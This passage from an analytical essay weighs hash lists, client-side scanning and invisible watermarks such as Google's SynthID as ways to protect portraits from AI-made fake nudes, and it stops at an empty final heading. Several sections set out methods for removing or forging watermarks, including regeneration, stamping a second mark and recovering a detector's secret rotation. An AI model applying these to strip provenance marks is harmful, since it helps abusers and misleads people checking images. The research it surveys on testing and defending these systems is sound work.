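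2. Whoever controls the list can widen it. This threatens people whose pictures a government or a company would like to find, such as protesters, members of persecuted groups and journalists' sources. Some widening happens openly and for good reasons, as with Ofcom's successive extensions of hash matching. In the EU talks, many member states want permission to look for new images and grooming as well as known images.

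3. The public cannot audit the list. Possessing child abuse images is a crime, so an outside researcher cannot collect the originals and compare them with the hashes. Apple planned to publish a single fingerprint of its whole list, which would have let users confirm that every phone carried the same one. This would have exposed a special list for one country but not a bad entry in the common list. People whose innocent pictures match such an entry bear the cost, and they have no way of finding out why.

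4. Checking before encryption weakens what encryption promises, which is that only the sender and the recipient learn anything about a message. Everyone who uses the service pays for this, and those who most need confidentiality pay more. The European Parliament and Council point out that victims of abuse need it too, to talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer.

5. A match leaves a record. Under the exemption, companies may keep the data for up to 12 months. All the companies that reported to the Commission send their finds to NCMEC in the United States, which forwards them to police in Europe. The person whom the company flags bears this cost, whether guilty or not, and may also lose an account. Google received 216 appeals from EU users against such suspensions in 2024 and reinstated 19 accounts.

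### The dispute over checking before encryption

Advocates of client-side scanning point to the abuse that encryption hides. Messaging, chat and email services accounted for about 1,015,000 NCMEC reports concerning the EU in 2022 but only 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the decline partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material. According to the Bundestag paper, a considerable share of the cases German police solve already depends on these reports. Each further copy of a known image harms the victim again, and scanning can stop it without anyone reading her abuser's other messages.

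On this view, client-side scanning is a compromise between no checks and access to every message, because a well-designed protocol reveals only matches with a narrow list. Two senior British intelligence technologists, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, argued in 2022 that such checks could be safe in many situations if several independent organisations controlled the list. The *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), on the IWF's website, calls for a more limited measure, permanent permission for voluntary detection, which matters mainly for messages that companies can already read.

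Cryptographers reply that the protocol protects only the information it was designed to withhold. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* cites a 2021 paper in which security researchers called client-side scanning, in effect, bulk interception spread across every device. Once the checking software is on a billion phones, its operator can change what it looks for by supplying a new list. Attackers can also study the hash function, because it is part of the software.

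More than 500 scientists made a similar case in September 2025 against an earlier draft of the EU rules. In their letter, quoted in Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, they wrote that on-device detection "inherently undermines" the protection encryption is meant to give, however engineers build it. Preneel was among the signatories, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. When the member states dropped compulsory on-device detection, researchers welcomed the change but still objected to voluntary scanning, as heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports.

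The argument that determined offenders can evade scanning by altering their pictures or moving to another app is weaker than the others. Meta still acted on 1.5 million items from EU users in 2024, although its scanning was public knowledge. Many people evidently take no precautions, but those who do are probably the most dangerous, so the number of finds somewhat overstates the protection.

Supporters and opponents of scanning differ most over how far to trust institutions. Apple's cryptography would have kept the company from reading anything below the match threshold, provided that the list of image hashes was honest and stayed narrow, which cryptography cannot guarantee. Someone who trusts courts, child-safety organisations and companies to keep the list to its purpose for decades can reasonably accept the scan. Apple's reversal weighs against that trust, because the company knew the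 design better than anyone and concluded that it could not contain the demands that would follow.

### A list of ordinary portraits

Using the same scanning systems against likeness abuse would require a far larger list of hashes. If one in ten of the EU's roughly 450 million people listed five photos each, the list would hold 225 million hashes, more than a hundred times as many as StopNCII's. False matches would rise in proportion unless services required closer matches, and portraits are especially prone to them.

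Apple's threshold would not help here. It relied on a pattern among people who collect abuse images, who tend to have many of them. A man who wants to make a fake nude of the woman from the staff page needs only her portrait, so a service would have to act on the first match. At that threshold, one in 100 ordinary accounts would get a false match each year (top row of the table above).

Most of the correct matches would also be innocent, such as a colleague putting the woman's portrait on a birthday card. In Germany, about half of the reports concerned no crime. With portraits, nearly all would concern no crime, because the photo is lawful and a match doesn't show what the uploader intends. A match could justify refusing the edit, but not closing an account or informing the police.

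An editing service that checks photos on its own servers has no encryption to weaken, because it has to read a photo to alter it. If it compares the photo with a list of protected portraits, refuses the edit when they match and keeps no record, a false match means that somebody doesn't get their edit and may have to appeal. The list would also be easier to audit than a list of child abuse images, because portraits are legal to possess and their owners could confirm that their own entries are correct. It would still be sensitive, since it would record which adults fear being faked.

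The EU's exemption for scanning private messages has the "sole objective" of finding and removing child sexual abuse material and reporting abuse. A messaging company could not rely on it to search European users' chats for fakes of adults, or for the portraits used to make them. To allow this, lawmakers would have to extend the exemption to lawful pictures of adults, the kind of expansion Apple's critics warned about in 2021.

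## SynthID, the most widely used invisible watermark

An invisible watermark would not require a list of portraits, because the signal is in the photo itself. The best evidence on how well such a signal lasts comes from SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 to mark the output of Google's own models.

### How the mark gets in and out

For images, SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder adds the watermark to a finished picture, and the detector gives any picture a score without needing the unmarked original. A high score suggests that the watermark is present.

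Gowal and colleagues, who described the system in October 2025, trained the encoder and detector together. The encoder marks a picture, and a program alters it at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it. The detector then has to tell the result from unmarked pictures altered in the same ways. A limit on visible change stops the encoder from simply making the mark stronger.

Some other schemes build the mark into the image generator, which can leave image quality unchanged. Google adds its mark afterwards so that one system covers all its models, including future ones. This changes every picture slightly and takes a little extra time. It also means the encoder could mark a camera photo as easily as an AI picture.

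The mark carries a payload, a string of bits that can identify the model or partner company behind a picture. SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. After everyday changes of random strength, the detector read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If bits failed independently, all 136 would be correct in only about 57% of pictures. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to bunch in badly damaged pictures, but a partner would still want to store its message with some repetition. Google tests for the mark separately from reading the payload, so the detector can detect the mark even when part of the payload is unreadable.

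Google sets the detector's threshold after training, using a held-out sample of unmarked pictures. If k of the n pictures in the sample score at least as high as a new upload, the upload gets the value

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If the sample has 9,999 pictures and Google will accept one false match in 1,000, the detector flags an upload only when nine or fewer of the sample score at least as high, because (9 + 1) / 10,000 is 0.001. The smallest possible p is 1 / (n + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 pictures. The guarantee also depends on new uploads resembling the sample. A second sample, of marked pictures, allows the same test in the other direction, and the detector can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

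Google's team tested invisibility by comparing marked and unmarked versions of images side by side. They wanted their accuracy at telling the two apart to be within ten percentage points of chance. Black-and-white pictures, logos and nearly uniform images were hard to mark invisibly, and Google can leave them unmarked. A portrait against a plain studio backdrop might pose a milder form of the same problem.

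### Detection after everyday changes

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven openly available rivals on 10,000 photographs, using their thirty everyday changes. They set each detector's threshold so that, under the strongest changes, it falsely matched 0.1% of unmarked photos on average. The table shows the share of marked photos the detectors caught. The best rivals were StegaStamp, an older academic method, and WAM, from Meta.

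| Change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, strongest setting | Best rival, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 99.8% (StegaStamp) |
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% (StegaStamp) |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100% (StegaStamp and WAM) |
| Text or logo on top | 100% | 100% | 100% (several) |
| Crops, rotations and flips | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.0% (WAM) |
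| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 56.0% (WAM) |
| All changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.4% (WAM) |

Most of the methods cope with noise and overlaid text, and SynthID-O outperforms the others mainly on crops, rotations and combinations of changes. Crops and rotations also defeat PDQ because a hash has to match the layout of one listed picture, whereas a watermark detector only has to find enough of a signal that it was trained to recognise after cropping.

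StegaStamp is robust partly because its watermark is easier to see. In a study with 10,000 ratings per method, outside raters looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. StegaStamp added the most visible flaws and SynthID-O the fewest.

SynthID-O is weakest when a picture has undergone several strong changes. It then missed about two marked photos in 100 and read 89% of payload bits correctly. The watermark also seems harder to detect in smaller photos. When the photos kept their original sizes, which averaged 469 by 387 pixels, detection at the strongest settings was above 97%, compared with 99.72% at the standard size. A portrait on a staff page may well be that small.

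Google ran these tests itself on the partner variant and chose which changes to make to the images. None of the changes involves a generative model redrawing the picture, though Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID withstands weak off-the-shelf models that do this. The sample is also too small to establish whether much lower false-match rates are practical, since 0.1% of 10,000 photos is only ten.

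### Who marks pictures and who can check them

Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time the paper appeared. The total had passed 20 billion pieces of content when Google let users of its Gemini chatbot check pictures, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By October 2026 it had passed 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google counts different things in these totals, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

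Other companies have adopted SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as Google's partners. OpenAI joined in May 2026 and puts SynthID in its images alongside signed metadata, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check files for content from Google's AI and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Support for Apple's models should follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

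The site reports only whether it detected a watermark in an image. xAI is not among the partners, so if the woman from the staff page uploaded the fake that Grok made of her, the site would probably find nothing. Google's FAQ warns that such a result does not rule out that AI made the image, but the result is easy to misread, and someone who wants to believe the fake could present it as proof that the picture is real.

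If the abuser had used Google's or OpenAI's tools instead, the watermark would help her show that the picture is fake. This could matter a great deal with an employer or a court, though it would not get the picture taken down.

Without a mark, she would have to rely on software that looks for traces of editing, which is much less dependable. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, tested such software on photos that an AI editor had changed on instruction. These editors redraw the whole photo, which removes most of the local traces that older detectors look for. No existing detector scored above 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Detectors that the researchers trained on the output of Google's Nano Banana scored 0.93 or more on that editor, but only 0.41 to 0.70 on another editor's versions of the same photos. Google marks its AI images, so the trace that those detectors learned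 may partly have been SynthID.

### Screenshots, false alarms and a confused chatbot

In July 2026 a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). By then people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms, The Next Web reports. The case is consistent with Google's figures for resizing and compression, but it is weak evidence of how often marks survive, because a fake whose mark had failed would not have led to the same story.

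Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, advises people to crop a screenshot closely around the picture before checking it. Surrounding buttons and text presumably make the watermark harder to find.

Checks through Gemini have been less reliable. In January, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini three times to check a doctored photo of a crying woman that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI tools, then called the photo authentic, and finally reported that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini mixed up the results for different pictures in one chat, giving both false alarms and misses.

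Neither test shows that the detector failed. Gemini is a language model that passes a picture to the detector and then writes an answer, and it can misreport a correct result or base its answer on its own reading of the picture. The public website removes that step, so tests there should be better evidence of how well SynthID itself works.

Some people have also complained that real photos were flagged as AI images. Berg (2026) told Google in February that the system had flagged genuine camera files as Google AI images after they were edited with masking tools in Adobe Lightroom. This is one person's account. On 21 October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

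Some flagged photos may carry a real mark without their owners knowing. Since February 2025, Google Photos has added SynthID to pictures that people alter with one of its generative editing tools, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). An assistant who tidied up a politician's photo with that tool would add the mark. But Google's decision to update the detector suggests that at least some of the five were flagged by mistake.

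According to the FAQ, the system flags unmarked files only in very rare cases, but Google gives no rate. People make about a million checks a day. If most of those files were unmarked and the rate were 0.1%, as in the paper, about 1,000 checks a day would give a false alarm.

### Two claims to have beaten the mark

In April 2026 a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. Google disputed the claim, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, which appears to reproduce a report from The Verge. The reporter had not tried the software, but judged that it did not let unskilled people remove or add the mark. Aloshdenny conceded that the method could at best stop the detector from finding the mark, which was still in the picture.

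That concession matters less to someone checking a picture than to Google, because a mark the detector cannot read is no use on the day of the check. But Google can update the detector at any time, and a better one might find the mark if the signal is still in the pixels. Google cannot change marks already in circulation, so Gowal and colleagues treat weaknesses in the encoder as more serious.

They also trained the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture it is in. This guards against forgery, because a mark copied from one picture to another should fail the check.

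Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *MARKNULL*, published in August. Their attack is no-box, and the attacker does not know which watermarking scheme made the mark. It uses a public image generator to produce a near-identical picture that no longer has a statistical link to the mark. Across nine other schemes, average bit accuracy fell to 53.14%, little better than guessing. A faster version takes half a second per picture.

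Cao and colleagues also report removing SynthID from all 20 images they tested, checking the results through Gemini. This is good evidence that the attack usually works, but the sample is too small to show that it always does. An attack that failed on one image in seven would still succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time.

Gemini's random errors are unlikely to explain this result. Even if Gemini missed half of all marks at random, it would miss 20 in a row only about once in a million such tests. The misses could still come from an error that affects every picture alike, such as Gemini repeating its first answer throughout one chat. To rule that out, a tester would check each picture before the attack, use a separate chat for each check, and include copies that had been saved and resized in the same way but not attacked.

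Even a perfect check through Gemini gives only a verdict, with no score, so it cannot show whether the attack destroyed the signal or only pushed it just below the threshold, where an updated detector might recover it. The 53% for the other schemes is more informative because the researchers could count the bits.

The result weakens Google's defence. Gowal and colleagues mainly aimed to make attacks by outsiders require too much computation to run on a large scale, and did not try to stop an attacker with full knowledge of the system. But this attack needs only half a second on a graphics card. Cao and colleagues also built a detector for pictures altered by their attack. An editing service could use something similar to treat such a picture with suspicion, though it would not learn what mark the picture had carried.

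### What a mark against editing would need

A SynthID mark means an AI made or edited the picture. It does not mean that editing services should leave the person in it alone, and it is usually added too late to protect them. If a stranger altered the woman's staff portrait with Google's tools, only the output would carry a mark. A service that refused every marked picture would still accept her original portrait, and it would stop people from improving their own AI images.

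Most of the technology would work for a mark with a different meaning. Google's tests used real photographs, so the figures for crops and compression should hold roughly for a portrait. Different people would have to use the encoder and the detector, and the detector's acceptable error rate would have to change.

Google and its partners apply the SynthID encoder to their own output, and private people can't use it to mark their photos. The woman, her employer or the maker of the photographer's camera would need access to the encoder to mark her portrait. The mark would also have to distinguish her portrait from AI output, or the public website would report her real photo as probably fake. The payload could do this, since a "do not edit" instruction needs only one bit, which the encoder could repeat 136 times. Even with 89% of the bits correct, a majority vote would almost always recover the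 instruction.

With only one bit, the service could not tell the woman from a stranger, so she could not retouch her own photo. To allow that, the payload would have to point to the photo's owner. Numbering the EU's 450 million residents takes 29 bits, and the payload has room for four such numbers. But somebody would have to keep a register of whom each number belongs to, which would recreate much of the privacy problem that the watermark was meant to avoid.

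Giving more people access to the encoder would raise the question of who may protect which photo, as a registry of portraits would. Anyone with the encoder can also make matching pairs of marked and unmarked pictures, which Gowal and colleagues say makes attacks much simpler.

An editing service would have to check every upload for SynthID, so it could not use Google's public website, which has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Google could run the check for other companies, but it would then receive pictures uploaded to its competitors. The public website deletes uploads after checking them but keeps a signature of each for 24 hours.

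Google could instead give every editing service its own copy of the detector. Each copy might leak, and Gowal and colleagues consider the watermark particularly easy to remove once a detector is public. An abuser would also have an immediate reason to try removing it, because the service would refuse to edit the portrait.

Google and OpenAI are the obvious companies to start with because both offer image editing to the public. OpenAI released its own detection tool in 2026, according to EBU Spotlight, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union. A stranger could still upload someone's portrait to a nudify site.

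An editing service would need a lower false-match rate than the public website. A mistake by the website gives one person a wrong answer, and that person can look for other evidence, but an editing service would act on the answer automatically. Suppose the service receives ten million pictures a day, including 1,000 marked portraits, and refuses all 1,000. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, it would also wrongly refuse about 10,000 other pictures, so only about one refusal in 11 would be correct. At 0.001%, it would wrongly refuse about 100, and about ten in 11 refusals would be correct.

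A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 might be acceptable for refusing edits, but the stricter threshold also misses more real watermarks, especially in small or heavily altered copies. Gowal and colleagues report SynthID-O's results only at a rate of 0.1%, or one in 1,000, so it is unclear how many cropped portraits would go undetected at the stricter rate.

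## Experiments in removing and forging watermarks

An editing service can set a stricter detection threshold when more of the watermark remains in the images it receives. Researchers mostly measure how much remains by counting bits.

### From matching bits to a verdict

Suppose a watermark carries 48 bits, and the detector accepts a picture when at least 41 of them agree with the expected message. Each bit read from an unmarked picture matches by chance about half the time. Of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible patterns of right and wrong bits, about 88 million have seven or fewer wrong, so the false-match rate is about 3 in 10 million.

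A photo with a 48-bit mark can lose seven bits and still pass. If an attack lowers bit accuracy to 53%, about 25 bits match on average, and the detector accepts only about two such pictures in a million, so the mark is effectively gone. The tests in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* used a looser threshold of 33 matching bits, which keeps false matches within 1%. At 53% accuracy, that threshold would still catch only about 2% of marked pictures.

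A long watermark can survive damage that destroys a short one. In a mark of 8,192 bits, 53% accuracy means about 246 more correct bits than guessing gives on average, and an excess that large would occur by chance only about three times in 100 million.

### Why redrawing removes a mark

A regeneration attack adds random noise to a picture, then uses a generative model to produce a clean picture from the result. In a studio portrait of a woman, her face, the backdrop and the shape of her collar remain detectable under the noise, so the model can reproduce them. The noise hides the tiny pixel changes that carried the watermark, and these cannot be reconstructed from the rest of the picture, so the model fills in new fine detail that carries no message.

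*Vanishing Watermarks* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that watermarks are vulnerable because they are invisible. The harder a mark is for people to see, the less a model trained to please them is rewarded for reproducing it. The paper's measurements look unreliable, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

Xuandong Zhao and colleagues gave a proof in 2024. According to Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, it covers every mark that changes the picture by no more than a fixed Euclidean distance. The core of the reasoning fits in one formula. Let Δ be the distance between the marked and unmarked versions of a photo, and σ the strength of the noise. Once the noise is in, the best possible detector has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres lie Δ/σ standard deviations from each other. If it may wrongly flag a share α of unmarked pictures, it can catch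 at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + Δ/σ)

of the marked ones. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. With α at 1%, a ratio Δ/σ of 5 lets the detector catch 99.6% of marked pictures. A ratio of 1 allows 9%, and a ratio of 0.5 only 3%. The generative model cannot improve these odds for the detector afterwards, because it works from the noisy picture alone and has no other source of information about the mark.

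Noise strong enough to destroy the watermark also destroys some real detail, which the model then replaces with generated detail. The resulting portrait may have slightly different eyelashes or a different weave in the jacket. These changes would matter to a photographer but probably not to someone making a fake nude.

The proof does not cover marks that change the picture a great deal. An image generator turns random noise into a picture step by step, and some schemes hide a pattern in the starting noise. The generator would have produced a different picture without the pattern, so Δ is very large, but nobody sees a flaw because there is no original to compare with. The staff portrait does have an original, and a mark must be small to leave it looking the same. The proof therefore applies to the photos that people like her would want to protect.

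### Redrawing against a second stamp

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, compared redrawing with a cruder attack, adding another watermark over the first. They reasoned that adding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same task, since both require finding a small change that flips the detector's result. Universities and companies give watermark encoders away, so an attacker needs no special skill.

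Researchers used six encoders to add a second watermark to pictures that already carried one of eight watermarks, testing 96 combinations across two image collections. A second watermark from the same scheme usually did the most damage to watermarks that an encoder had added to a finished picture. For the two watermarks that a generator builds in while making the picture, one of the encoders from other schemes did the most damage.

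To choose the right encoder, the attacker has to know which scheme made the first mark. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify it from the picture alone, using about 500 examples of each scheme. The classifier was right for 95% of pictures similar to its training examples and for 88% of pictures from a different collection. It also mistook about a third of the unmarked pictures in that second collection for marked ones, an error that only slightly reduces the quality of the attacker's image.

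The table shows how many marks the detectors still found in the second collection, with thresholds set for 1% false matches. Before the attacks, 98% to 100% of the bits were read correctly in the six marks that carry a message. The second-mark columns show results for the complete attack, in which the classifier chooses the encoder. Bulychev and colleagues kept the redrawing mild enough that it damaged the pictures no more than the second mark did, as measured by a combination of eight quality measures.

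| Original mark | Detected after a redraw | Detected after a second mark | Bits right after a second mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature (built in by the generator) | 4% | 4% | 54% |
| Tree-Ring (built in by the generator) | 96% | 28% | No message |
| Pixel Seal | 8% | 3% | 51% |
| Video Seal | 26% | 5% | 52% |
| WAM | 35% | 86% | 71% |
| StegaStamp | 98% | 22% | 59% |
| ZoDiac | 98% | 46% | No message |
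| RoSteALS | 100% | 99% | 75% |

Stable Signature carries 48 bits, so it is close to the worked example above. Its bit accuracy fell from 98.1% to 53.5%. Unmarked pictures scored 53.1%, so almost none of the mark was left.

The RoSteALS and WAM watermarks mostly stayed detectable, but an owner could no longer read the messages in them. Watermarks of this kind use error correction, which typically fails once fewer than about 90% of the bits are right. A service checking only for a "do not edit" mark could still have refused most of these pictures, but it could not have used the mark to look up whose portrait it was.

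The attack depends on having an encoder. Google shares SynthID's only with its partners, so an outsider cannot stamp a second SynthID mark at will. But a scheme that lets people mark their own portraits has to give them the encoder, and an abuser could get it the same way. A service could respond by refusing any picture with a readable mark from that scheme, whatever message the mark carries. Restamping would then not help the abuser, but anyone could block any photo by marking it.

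### Attacks on an unknown scheme

Bulychev and colleagues conclude from "Erasing the Invisible", a watermark-removal contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, that knowing the watermarking scheme helps an attacker. Attacks by people who knew the scheme but not its secret key did better than those by people who knew neither.

Other researchers have looked for a weakness that all schemes share. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues presented UnMarker, an attack that does not need to query the detector. As Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, a mark has to work on any picture, stay invisible and survive ordinary changes, and Kassis and colleagues argue that only a picture's spectrum can carry such a signal. The spectrum is the strength of each wave pattern in the picture, the same kind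 of description that PDQ uses. An attacker who disturbs the right part of the spectrum can therefore damage a mark without knowing how it works.

Aistov and colleagues tested a related idea on six watermarks that image generators build in, and removed or greatly weakened most of them. Gaussian Shading resisted the attack, which they attribute to how it spreads its message across all of the starting noise. They tried 20 variants of the attack on each scheme, kept the one the detector caught least often, and used the same public model that had generated the images. An attacker facing an unknown watermark on a photo would have neither advantage.

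*Disentangle and Drop* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker with much less information, who has only the marked picture and does not know the scheme, the key or the message. The researchers trained a network to split a picture into its visible structure and a remainder, which should hold most of the mark, and to rebuild the picture without the remainder. One setting gave competitive removal on seven schemes, including StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring, and the pictures still looked good. Stronger settings raised the removal score partly by spoiling the picture, so any report of removal should also measure image quality.

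This fits with MarkNull, the August 2026 attack that left nine schemes at about 53% bit accuracy without knowing which one it faced.

If an encoder adds the same faint pattern to every picture, an attacker can average many marked pictures until their contents blur into grey and mostly the pattern remains. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, lists averaging among the known removal attacks, along with attacks developed against substitute detectors. Averaging would not work against a mark that differs from picture to picture.

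### When the edit itself removes the mark

Someone who wants to turn the portrait into a fake may not need any of these attacks, because modern AI editors regenerate the whole picture when they make an edit.

The tests in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* included real photos marked with VINE or TrustMark, two schemes that add 100 bits to an existing picture. Both marks survived compression and blurring well. After an edit with FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor that follows written instructions, the detector found VINE in 24% of bedroom photos, 42% of church photos and 65% of general photos. The figures for TrustMark were 16%, 42% and 61%. Each figure comes from only 30 photos, edited several times.

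The edits to bedrooms and churches changed the type of scene, while some edits to general photos only changed the lighting or added a small object. An undressing edit leaves the face and background mostly in place, so its effect on a watermark may be closer to that of the edits to general photos. The editor also matters. With DiffusionCLIP, an older editor, the detector still found the same two marks in at least 95% of bedroom and church photos.

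Average bit accuracy doesn't show how many photos fail detection. VINE's 100-bit watermark averaged 81% bit accuracy on general photos, well above the 63% needed for detection, yet more than a third of the photos failed. Some photos must have kept nearly the whole message while others lost it.

Training the decoder on up to 3,200 edited bedroom photos left its detection rate between 15% and 23%, within five percentage points of where it started. The decoder memorised the training pictures, which did not help it detect watermarks in new ones.

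A theorem in the same paper explains why this can happen. If an edit lets through I bits of information about a message of B bits, any decoder will get the complete message wrong in at least

1 − (I + 1)/B

of cases. With a 100-bit message and 20 bits getting through, that is at least 79%, however good the decoder. A single "do not edit" instruction would need far less information, so the theorem alone does not rule it out. The failed training is the better evidence that the editor had left almost nothing to find.

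Training the editor worked much better. SafeMark, the modified editing process from the same study, raised detection to between 98.9% and 100% for the two marks on real photos, and its edits looked almost the same as ordinary ones. Its edits of unmarked photos triggered the detector at most 1.1% of the time, and photos with random messages kept their own messages, which suggests that SafeMark preserves existing marks rather than adding the expected message to every photo.

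Lee and Cho's results look far more encouraging for the marks. They edited pictures carrying eight other marks with five AI editors, asking for changes such as a different object, style or background. Tree-Ring survived in 63% to 80% of cases, and the other seven marks in 98.6% to 100%. After further changes such as compression or blurring, detectors found the marks ZoDiac and PRC in 80% to 93% of pictures on average, and the four strongest marks in at least 99%. After five edits in a row, detection of Tree-Ring had fallen from 98% to 6%, while detection of five other marks was still 100%.

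Some of the thresholds were looser than intended and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of unmarked pictures instead of 1%. Correcting them lowered detection by at most about four percentage points, so this does not explain the gap between the two studies. The studies also used different marks and editors. VINE and TrustMark make small changes to a finished photo, whereas nearly all of Lee and Cho's marks are built into a generator's starting noise, so they shape the whole picture and cannot be added to an existing photo.

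ZoDiac is the exception, because its encoder can fit a similar pattern to an existing picture. Its watermark survived editing alone in at least 98.6% of cases, the most promising result for a photo like the staff portrait. But the second-stamp attack cut detection to 46%, so ZoDiac looks better suited to withstanding careless editing than deliberate removal.

If the woman marks her portrait with something like VINE, the mark may be readable in the photo someone uploads for editing but missing from the edited image. A sharing service that later receives the fake would then find no mark linking it to her portrait, even if it runs the right detector. An editing service that checks uploads has the same problem with copies that another tool has already altered. Judging by the FLUX.1 Kontext figures, between a third and five-sixths of such copies would arrive without a readable mark.

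*Rel-Zero* (2026) leaves the photo untouched and stores a separate record of how parts of the picture relate to one another. AI edits change the pixels drastically but tend to preserve these relations, so the record might link a fake to the original portrait. The method would also work for photos that are already online. In practice it is closer to a hash list than to a watermark. It would need a registry, and portraits against the same studio backdrop might have similar records here too.

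### Marks that aim to survive a redraw

One way to make marks last is to include AI editing in the encoder's training, so that it learns to hide bits where an editor will leave them intact. VINE's designers took this approach. They found that editing removes fine detail, and trained the mark on simpler kinds of damage that have a similar effect. It still disappeared from most bedroom and church photos edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, so training against one kind of editing does not guarantee that a mark will survive another.

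The other approach is to put the watermark in the compressed form of the image that the generative model works on. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator, compresses the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 pixel picture into 16,384 numbers, called the latent representation, and generates images in that form. This compression may remove a signal that exists only in fine pixel detail, but a signal written into the latent representation is more likely to survive.

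In *BiSLW*, Pandit (2026) writes the same message twice into an image's latent representation, once in the coarse patterns that set the layout and once in the fine ones that set the texture. The decoder reads both copies and averages them. Pandit trained the system on 100,000 real photos, damaging them with compression, cropping and regeneration. On CLIC, a collection used to test image compression, it read 94% of a 48-bit message correctly after a combination of ordinary changes, against 91% for the best earlier method. Pandit calls this far superior, but the gain is modest.

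Accuracy after regeneration was nearly perfect, but the watermark's training had included regeneration, so this result is weak evidence that it would survive an editor not used in training. The approach should work on real photos, but compressing and reconstructing a portrait loses some fine detail even without the watermark.

### A security proof and its conditions

In October 2026, Lee and Chang published a watermarking scheme with a proof of security against removal in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. It builds on watermarks that set the signs of the generator's starting noise. A secret code determines whether each of the 16,384 numbers in that noise is positive or negative, and the detector works backwards from the finished picture to estimate the signs.

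An attacker can damage the code in the basic version, with very little change to the picture, by finding the numbers closest to zero and flipping their signs. An earlier defence mixed all the numbers together with a secret rotation, so that the attacker no longer knew which direction to change them in. Lee and Chang showed that someone who can query the detector enough times can recover that rotation. They needed about 268 million queries, which took 23 hours on five graphics cards with their own copy of the detector. People take about nine months to make that many checks on SynthID, but the attacker needs to succeed only once, because the rotation never changes.

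The scheme keeps the secret rotation and adds a new one for each picture, which scrambles half of the numbers. The other half encodes how to undo that new rotation. The proof shows that an efficient attacker does essentially no better than someone adding random noise √2 times as strong. The factor of √2 arises because an attacker might discover which half is which and concentrate the same total change on one half, making the change to each number there √2 times as strong.

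The detector compares 8,192 recovered signs with the ones it expects, and accepts the picture if fewer than t are wrong. If the signs recovered from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin tosses, the chance of a false match is the number of sign patterns with fewer than t errors, divided by 2⁸¹⁹². With t set at about 3,570, nearly 44% of the signs, the false-match rate would be near 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

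In tests on 100 pictures for each condition, the mark survived regeneration at three strengths. Detection after JPEG compression was at least 93%. The targeted sign-flipping attack removed the simple version of the mark from at most 8% of pictures, no more than random noise of the same size did.

The guarantee has four conditions:

1. The codes and random-number functions behind it must be secure, which is an ordinary assumption in cryptography.
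2. The attacker must send all questions to the detector in one batch. Lee and Chang expect that someone who could adapt each question to the last answer, and ask enough of them, would probably recover the secret. They suggest limiting how often each account can query the detector.
3. The proof compares attacks of limited size on the latent numbers. It does not cover an attacker who exploits the step from finished picture back to starting noise, or an edit that redraws the scene.
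4. The mark has to be there before the picture exists, so the scheme works only for generated images. A camera photo has no starting noise that anyone chose.

The last condition also removes the apparent conflict with the 2024 proof. Zhao and colleagues showed that enough noise and a good generative model remove any small change to a picture. Lee and Chang start from a mark that is not a small change, and promise only that clever attacks are hardly better than crude noise, which still removes the mark if there is enough of it. An AI company could use the scheme to label the pictures its generator makes, but the woman could not use it to protect her portrait.

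### Copied and counterfeit marks

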